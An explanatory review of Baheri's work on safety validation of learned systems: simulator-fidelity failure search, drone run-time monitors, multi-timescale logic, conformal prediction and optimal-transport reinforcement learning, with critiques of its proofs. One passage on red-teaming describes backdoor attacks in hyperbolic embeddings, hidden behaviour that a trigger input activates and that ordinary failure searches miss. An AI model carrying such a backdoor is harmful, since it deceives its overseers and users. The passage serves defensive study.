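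The paper contains six theorems but no experiments. The theorems assume that small changes in the environment or simulator cause only limited changes in the results. This is often unrealistic, and Yancosek and Baheri acknowledged that robustness values can jump when a system's behaviour changes abruptly. The convergence theorem also assumes that each search reaches a stationary point, where small adjustments bring no improvement, and then concludes that the pair reaches the best solution. This conclusion does not follow, because a stationary point can be better than nearby solutions and still be poor.

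*SAVME* (2023) presents a method that learns fidelity settings and likely failure scenarios at the same time, because trying every combination of settings would be impractical.

### Baheri's case for mixed simulators

In *Exploring the role of simulator fidelity in the safety validation*, an essay for *AI Magazine*, Baheri (2023) explained the reasoning behind this work. Proving that a complex learned system is always safe may be impossible, so engineers should also search for conditions in which it fails. Simulation lets them do this without endangering anyone. But a crude simulator may miss subtle failures, while an accurate one may be too slow for a broad search. Baheri concluded that engineers should combine the two, using fast runs to cover more situations and accurate runs where precision matters.

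Baheri also warned that if the low-fidelity simulator needs far less computation, the program will use it more often, and the failures it finds may be less reliable. A middle level of fidelity helps only if it adds information that the low-fidelity simulator lacks. The essay therefore argued that engineers should improve the low-fidelity simulator during the search instead of just switching away from it when necessary. Baheri hoped that tuning this simulator across many tasks would also help it reproduce failures in situations nobody had tested.

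For future work, Baheri suggested switching automatically to accurate simulators when a likely failure appears, running many simulations in parallel, and adding real-world data to simulated scenes. He also proposed explaining why a run failed so that designers could fix the cause. His most useful suggestion for safety claims was to find possible failures with falsification, then examine them in more detail with formal verification, and finally check the most critical ones in real-world tests.

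That last step matters because Baheri's method measures the errors of a simulator that needs little computing power against an accurate simulator, not against reality. If both leave out the same problem, such as the tracking fault in Uber's car, their results can match perfectly and still be wrong. Comparing the simulators with recordings from real vehicles might reveal such a fault, but more computing power would not.

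### Checking aircraft before and during flight

*A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) details the FAA project's checks, which combine several kinds of evidence. It is a position paper, and much of it describes work the team intended to do.

The part before flight tests the system but does not formally verify it. It includes the multi-fidelity Bayesian search and a version that uses RL to train an adversary, which earns reward for making the system fail. Baheri and Jared Beard had tried this version in a small grid world, where information from a low-fidelity simulator guided the adversary in a high-fidelity one. Baheri and colleagues reported that this guidance reduced the number of high-fidelity runs needed to find failures.

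Reachability analysis is the part closest to proof. It calculates every position an aircraft could reach within a short time. If a drone is flying at 5 metres per second and its acceleration stays between −2 and 2 metres per second squared, it will travel between 6 and 24 metres in three seconds. It might therefore reach a boundary 20 metres ahead, but it cannot reach one 30 metres ahead. Engineers would calculate these ranges in advance and store them in tables, because the full calculation is too slow for use in flight.

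A run-time monitor would look up the range for the drone's current speed and acceleration and check it against STL rules. If a violation seemed possible, the monitor would warn the main controller or switch to a backup. Baheri and colleagues argued that this guarantees safety if the monitor detects every danger in time and the backup provably avoids it. The guarantee also depends on the model of the drone and the assumed limits on wind. They did not consider other aircraft that can be neither controlled nor predicted.

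The last part is a statistical check. The program runs the neural network several times with some of its units randomly switched off and small errors added to its inputs. If the recommended actions vary widely, the network is probably in unfamiliar conditions, and the program looks for a safer action. This can catch some mistakes, but not those where the network gives the same wrong answer every time.

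The team planned to try the system on an eight-rotor drone at a model-aircraft field in Virginia, with simulated aircraft as traffic. That would test the software on real hardware without risking a collision between two drones.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes initial guidance from the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA. EASA asks for checks against a formal specification, numerical bounds on how well a model performs on new data, and evidence of stable behaviour across all intended operating conditions, including rare ones. Failure searches can contribute evidence about rare conditions, but they do not produce the numerical bounds.

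### Writing rules at several timescales

A formal specification can be awkward to write for a machine that works on several timescales. A car's controller may adjust acceleration every few milliseconds, correct its lane position over a second and complete a journey over an hour. *SMTL* (Baheri and Wei, 2025) extends metric temporal logic (MTL), a relative of STL, with an operator that assigns each rule to a level of detail.

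In their driving example, a rule at the lowest level requires the car's acceleration to match the command closely for 10 milliseconds. A rule at the middle level requires a moving car to return to the centre of its lane within half a second. The rule at the highest level requires the car to stay safely parked for five seconds after it arrives. One formula combines all three, and each level has its own time steps, so a program does not need to check the parking rule every millisecond.

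Baheri and Wei reported fewer collisions in simulations when agents followed SMTL specifications instead of MTL ones. They also offered a proof that SMTL can express requirements that MTL cannot, but its main example fails. They present two signals that differ at one instant and claim that no MTL formula can distinguish them. The formula "p is always true for the first second" does, because p is false at that instant in only one of the signals. SMTL's advantage more plausibly comes from its access to several descriptions of the same run. Writing requirements in a better language does not verify that a controller meets them.

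### A statistical guarantee for predictions

Conformal prediction provides a numerical guarantee about a model's predictions, though not directly about safety. It puts a range around each prediction and limits how often the true answer falls outside it. David Millard, Lars Lindemann and Baheri applied it to neural operators in *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators* (2025). A neural operator predicts a whole function, such as the temperature at every point on a surface, instead of a single number.

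The standard method divides the data into a training set and a calibration set. After training, researchers measure the model's error on each of the n calibration examples and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If they accept an error rate of α, they take the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and extend the range that far on either side of the prediction. With 99 examples and an α of 0.1, they take the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.4, the range is the prediction plus or minus 0.4, and it will contain the true answer at least 90% of the time.

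This holds for any model, although a bad one will produce wide ranges. It requires the calibration data and future cases to be independent draws from the same distribution. Failure searches cannot supply ordinary calibration data, because they deliberately choose unusual cases. A new controller can also break the assumption, for the same reason that the highway car's predictor needed retraining. The 90% is an average over all cases, so the range can fail more often in rare and dangerous situations.

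### Deliberate attacks

Baheri's newest project looks for failures that an adversary might cause. In September 2026, RIT announced a grant for the project, whose title is "Red-Teaming and Assurance for Geometric AI in Defense Autonomy". The money comes from a national programme that supports academic centres in cybersecurity. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The project will develop safety tools and benchmarks for symmetry-aware AI, which builds known symmetries into a model. For example, if a scene rotates, the model's predicted direction of travel rotates with it.

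Baheri had already written about one such weakness in an October 2025 paper, listed on his page in the online bibliography dblp, about backdoor attacks that exploit the curvature of hyperbolic embeddings. These embeddings represent data as points in a curved space, which suits tree-like data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a trigger appears in the input. A search that varies only weather and traffic would probably miss a backdoor, because the trigger may not be among the settings it changes.

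### Why a clean search is not proof

A single counterexample, once confirmed in the accurate simulator, refutes the claim that the simulated system always meets its specification. A search that finds no counterexample proves nothing about the settings it did not try. The 2024 highway task has nine uncertain settings, and testing every combination of ten values for each would take a billion runs. Shahrooei and colleagues' searches used 200 iterations. Even if all 200 had passed, engineers could not have used the usual formula to put an upper limit on the failure rate, because it requires independent random tests and the search program did not choose its tests that way.

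Engineers could use a passing run to show that nearby settings are safe if they knew how quickly the robustness value can change. If a run scores 2 and the value cannot change by more than 4 per unit of distance, every setting less than 0.5 away is safe too. Baheri and Kochenderfer assumed that such a limit exists but did not calculate it for any controller.

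## Optimal transport applied to risk and rewards

A robustness value describes a single run. Several of Baheri's later papers describe an agent's typical behavior with probability distributions, such as the share of time it spends in each state, and compare these distributions using optimal transport.

### Distance between distributions

Suppose a robot spends 70% of its time at a charging point and 30% beside a staircase 3 metres away, and its designers would prefer 90% and 10%. Turning the first distribution into the second means moving 0.2 of the probability a distance of 3, which costs 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. With more than two places there are many ways to do the rearranging, and each is called a transport plan. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

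W = smallest possible total of (probability moved × distance moved)

The designer chooses the ground cost, which determines the transport cost of each move. Baheri's risk papers use squared distance, so the same move has a transport cost of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8.

A more common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the two probabilities at each point and ignores how far apart the points are. It adds up p × log(p/q), so it becomes infinite if the first distribution puts any probability where the second has none. If a robot always stands 5 metres from the charger when it should be at the charger, the KL divergence is infinite. It stays infinite when the robot moves to 4 metres, so it gives no sign of progress during training, while the Wasserstein distance falls from 5 to 4. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Warwick survey by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues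 (2026), gives this as the practical reason for using optimal transport in RL. It adds that KL is often good enough, and needs less computation, when the distributions already overlap well.

### Keeping an agent near a safe reference

Baheri (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning through Optimal Transport Theory*, proposed this objective:

maximise expected reward − λ × D(P_policy, P_reference)

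P_policy is the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. P_reference expresses prior knowledge or preferences about which states are safe. The paper calls it a "risk distribution", which is confusing because a high probability marks a safe state. D is the transport cost between the two distributions, and λ sets the weight of that cost. Unlike constrained RL, this objective sets no limit on the cost.

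The paper contains four theorems and no experiment. All four take the reference as given.

The first theorem is that the policy with the lowest transport cost is "safer", in the sense that its state distribution is closest to the reference. This is true by definition. The second is that the best achievable score with the penalty is no higher than the best without it, which holds because the penalty is never negative.

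The third, more substantive theorem shows that raising λ never moves the best policy further from the reference. As with the multiplier in the Lagrangian method, a larger λ can make a careful policy outscore a more rewarding one. Designers can therefore use λ to adjust how close the policy stays to the reference, although the theorem does not specify which value to choose.

The fourth theorem is false as stated. It claims that the policy closest to the reference distribution also spends the most time in states that are individually close to that distribution. A counterexample is a corridor whose safe places are the two ends, at 0 and 10 metres, each with half of the reference probability. The average squared distance to the reference is 25 from the middle and 50 from either end, so the middle counts as the closest state. But a policy that matches the reference perfectly never goes there.

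A year later came a working algorithm. Shahrooei and Baheri (2024), in *Optimal Transport-Assisted Risk-Sensitive Q-Learning*, assumed that domain experts would supply the reference. After each episode, their program calculates the cheapest plan for turning the agent's state distribution into the reference. If the plan moves probability from one state to another, the agent earns a bonus for making that move:

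bonus = β × probability moved × squared distance

They tested it on a 15×15 grid with obstacles, using 500 episodes and five random seeds. No expert took part. Each cell's safety value started at 1 and dropped by 0.3 for every adjacent border or obstacle, except at the goal, where it stayed at 1. An agent that matched this reference exactly would spread its time over the whole grid instead of settling at the goal, so the agent had to rely on the ordinary reward to get there.

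The new agent hit obstacles 30% less often than standard Q-learning and settled on a route about 150 episodes sooner. It also had a higher return, but Shahrooei and Baheri noted that this return includes the bonus, so the two agents' returns are not directly comparable. The collision result is also ambiguous because the count covers all 500 episodes, and an agent that learns its route sooner will hit fewer obstacles even if that route is no safer. Counting collisions after both agents had settled would show whether the final route was safer.

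### Risk without an expert

Expert references are hard to obtain, so *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Shahrooei and Baheri, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need them. It modifies SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that learns from the action the agent actually takes next. In each state, the method turns the current value estimates into a distribution over actions, does the same with the updated target values, and calculates the transport plan that turns the first distribution into the second. An action's risk score U is the net probability flowing into or out of it, divided by the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The agent usually picks the action with the highest Q − βU, where Q is the action's estimated value and β is the weight given to risk.

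In their example, β is 0.5. One action has a value of 0.4 and a risk score of 0.62, which gives a risk-adjusted value of 0.09. Another has a value of 0.3 and a risk score of 0.37, which gives about 0.115. Ordinary SARSA would choose the first action, and the modified version chooses the second.

The transport plan isn't needed to rank the actions. If an action has a probability of 0.4 in the first distribution and 0.3 in the second, its net flow is 0.1 under every plan. The Wasserstein distance is the same for all actions in a state, so it changes the size of the penalties but not their order. Subtracting the second probability from the first would give the same ranking, without the heavy computation that Shahrooei and Baheri listed as the method's main limitation.

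According to their theorem, a large enough β reduces the agent's long-run time in states labelled risky to at most some fraction c of ordinary SARSA's, with c below 1. This assumes the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks in the standard way. The theorem cannot hold in general. The algorithm doesn't use the labels, so the theorem would apply equally if someone swapped them, and no agent can spend less time both in a set of states and outside it. The proof relies on an informal claim that dangerous actions have unstable values, but a cliff with a fixed penalty of 49 points is dangerous and perfectly predictable.

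The experiments are more encouraging. In the cliff task, the agent must reach a goal without entering a trap region that forces it over the edge. In the rover task, it cannot see obstacles directly. The table shows average failures, which are falls in the cliff task and collisions in the rover task.

| Task | SARSA | Q-learning | Risk-averse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, 10×7, low uncertainty | 72.74 | 61.46 | 21.74 |
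| Cliff, 10×7, high uncertainty | 196.94 | 77.56 | 30.14 |
| Cliff, 30×21, high uncertainty | 523.64 | 362.66 | 196.48 |
| Rover, 10×10, low uncertainty | 2,805.73 | not tested | 2,663.48 |
| Rover, 10×10, high uncertainty | 9,039.29 | not tested | 8,948.18 |
| Rover, 30×30, high uncertainty | 30,026.71 | not tested | 30,026.71 |

In the first row, failures fell by about 70% compared with SARSA and 65% compared with Q-learning, although the paper's text gives 35% and 30%. The cliff results are the best evidence of a safety gain in this group of papers, and average reward also rose. On the rover task the gain was 5% at most. Shahrooei and Baheri explained that when different states look alike to the agent, its value estimates become unreliable, and so does a risk score built on them. Rewards also rose on a third task, a grid with slippery cells, but the paper reports no failure counts for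 it.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Inverse RL infers from demonstrations the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing, but the answer is never unique. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every policy by 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 without changing any decision. Potential shaping also leaves decisions unchanged. It in effect adds a reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes to the reward that leave the best policies the same.

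In *Understanding Reward Ambiguity Through Optimal Transport Theory in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baheri (2023) proposed representing each candidate reward as a point in a space with Wasserstein distances. The average distance between candidates measures the ambiguity, and the candidate with the smallest total distance to the others, the "centroid", serves as a benchmark. The centroid is not necessarily the right reward, because the demonstrator's real reward may lie at the edge of the group.

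Distance can also mislead, because adding 100 to every reward would move a candidate a long way without altering any choice. Zhu and colleagues make the general point that the distance depends on how rewards are represented, and that shaping changes it unless the representation treats shaped rewards as equivalent. Baheri did not specify such a representation. Two of the proofs use the ordinary difference between two rewards at each state and action, which involves no transport.

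The paper has four theorems:

1. With enough demonstrations, the inferred reward converges to the true one, under unspecified "regularity conditions". This conflicts with the ambiguity itself, because a reward and the same reward plus 1 produce identical demonstrations, however many there are.
2. A centroid exists if the space of rewards is compact (roughly, closed and bounded), and it is unique if the ground metric is strictly convex. The first part holds. The second fails for two candidates at 0 and 10 on a line, since every point between them has a total distance of 10.
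3. Noise in the demonstrations shifts the inferred reward by a bounded amount. The proof assumes a bound on the noise's effect, which is nearly the conclusion.
4. Ambiguity grows with the number of state-action pairs, if rewards vary smoothly over a compact space. The proof argues only that the variance "should" increase.

Baheri ran no experiments and left testing to future work. Millard and Baheri (2026) later tested a related idea in *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* They combined rewards that separate "clients" had inferred from their own demonstrations, using a Wasserstein barycenter, which is the distribution with the smallest average transport cost to a given group of distributions. They reported gains from the barycenter in grid worlds with 3 to 20 clients. They also proved that the resulting policy's return stays close to the expert's, within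 a gap that grows with the square root of the clients' average error. The guarantee requires each client to have already inferred a fairly accurate reward, so it does not remove the ambiguity in the individual rewards.

### Steadier and faster learning

Three algorithms from 2025 use optimal transport to improve training. The papers report results on reward, but none reports a separate count of safety violations.

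*Wasserstein Adaptive Value Estimation for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Baheri, Shahrooei and Salgarkar, 2025) presents WAVE, a method meant to stabilise value estimates. In actor-critic methods, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. WAVE penalises the critic when the distribution of its estimates shifts sharply between updates. The penalty's weight starts at 2.0 and falls towards 0.3 as the agent's recent rewards improve. Because the penalty compares the estimates as a group, it would not detect two states swapping their estimates.

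On a simple robot navigation task, WAVE earned about 25% more reward than TD3. It also did better on two standard tasks, an inverted pendulum and a two-link arm called Acrobot. Baheri and colleagues proved that the critic's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k updates, but only if its loss function is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. They acknowledged that neural networks may not satisfy this condition. Their argument that the penalty steadies the updates also needs a stronger assumption. They assumed that the penalty pulls against the ordinary update, but if the pull is weak and the penalty's weight is large, the penalty can add more variation than it removes.

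In *Wasserstein Barycenter Soft Actor-Critic*, Shahrooei and Baheri (2025) trained two actors. The pessimistic actor is trained on the lower of two value estimates. The optimistic actor is trained on their average plus a bonus where they differ, since a difference may point to something worth exploring. The agent explores with the barycenter of the two policies. If both policies are bell curves, the barycenter is a bell curve whose mean and standard deviation are weighted averages of theirs. For example, if the pessimistic policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, and the optimistic policy has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.6, a weight of 0.25 on the optimistic policy gives a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

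The table compares the new method with soft actor-critic (SAC), which it builds on, and with optimistic actor-critic (OAC), an earlier exploration method. It shows average reward and standard deviation over five trials.

| Simulated body | New method | SAC | OAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,565 ± 189 | 5,307 ± 418 | 5,867 ± 292 |
| Half cheetah | 6,466 ± 1,411 | 5,410 ± 2,219 | 5,211 ± 2,354 |
| Walker | 4,417 ± 703 | 3,939 ± 262 | 4,113 ± 217 |
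| Humanoid | 5,701 ± 463 | 5,087 ± 170 | 4,850 ± 279 |

The new method had the highest average on three of the four, though the half cheetah results vary so much that five trials are too few to rank the methods there. Shahrooei and Baheri also proved that the blended policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its actions are, is at least the weighted average of the other two policies' entropies. The proof is sound for the bell-curve policies they used.

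They suggested that starting cautiously "could also offer a framework for safer exploration", but did not test this. The pessimism is about future reward, so it leads the agent to avoid hazards only if the reward penalises them. The caution may also be brief, because with their published formula and setting, the weight on the optimistic policy reaches 1 after a tenth of the training.

The third algorithm, from *Wasserstein-Barycenter Consensus for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baheri, 2025), coordinates a team by calculating the barycenter of the agents' behavior and penalising each agent for straying from it. In a test with three agents, each heading for its own target while avoiding the others, Baheri reported roughly double the performance of agents trained independently with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, and a 50% improvement over agents coordinated with a KL penalty.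 The reward included a collision penalty, but the paper doesn't report collisions separately.

Baheri's convergence theorem gives a factor by which the largest difference between agents shrinks at each update. The factor is 1 − x in the theorem's statement but 2(1 − x) in its proof, where x depends on the learning rate and the penalty. If x is 0.1, the proof's factor is 1.8 instead of 0.9, which does not guarantee that the difference shrinks. The proof also leaves out the effect of the reward, although agents with separate targets have good reason to behave differently. *Geometry-Aware Decentralized Sinkhorn for Wasserstein Barycenters* (Baheri and Vahid, 2025) shows how agents on an unreliable network can approximate a barycenter without a central computer.

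### Choosing the cost and the reference

Zhu and colleagues describe the first two risk papers as attempts to shape where an agent goes through a soft mechanism rather than a hard constraint. They warn that a poor reference can push learning in the wrong direction. They also note that the learning rule in the 2023 paper requires dividing the overall transport cost among individual states, but only the 2024 paper specified how. They place the team algorithm among applications with less mature evidence. They contrast their own survey, which goes into algorithmic detail, with a 2024 overview by Baheri and Kochenderfer that covers teams of agents and discusses the potential of optimal transport "at a high level".

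Computation limits all these methods. A transport plan between two distributions over N states has N² entries, so the 15×15 grid needs about 50,000 and a problem with 10,000 states needs 100 million. The usual faster method, Sinkhorn iteration, finds a smoothed plan but still handles all N² entries at each step. Zhu and colleagues describe ways to reduce the work, such as comparing samples or one-dimensional projections, but these change the distance being minimised. Zhu and colleagues also found no unified procedure for setting the various weights and tolerances.

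The ground cost matters at least as much. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall may be 1 metre apart in a straight line but 20 metres apart on foot. The 2024 grid experiment uses squared straight-line distance, which ignores such walls, whereas Zhu and colleagues suggest travel distance for navigation.

Neither kind of distance measures danger. Suppose the reference keeps an agent at one safe spot all the time. Policy A spends 10% of its time in a harmless field 5 metres away, and policy B spends 30% of its time on a cliff edge 1 metre away. Using plain distance, the transport cost is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so B is "safer" by the definition in Baheri's first theorem. If the designer instead sets the cost of moving to the cliff edge at 10, B's total rises to 3 and the order reverses. The theorem holds in both cases, and a good score on a small grid would show only that one choice of cost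 and reference suited that grid.
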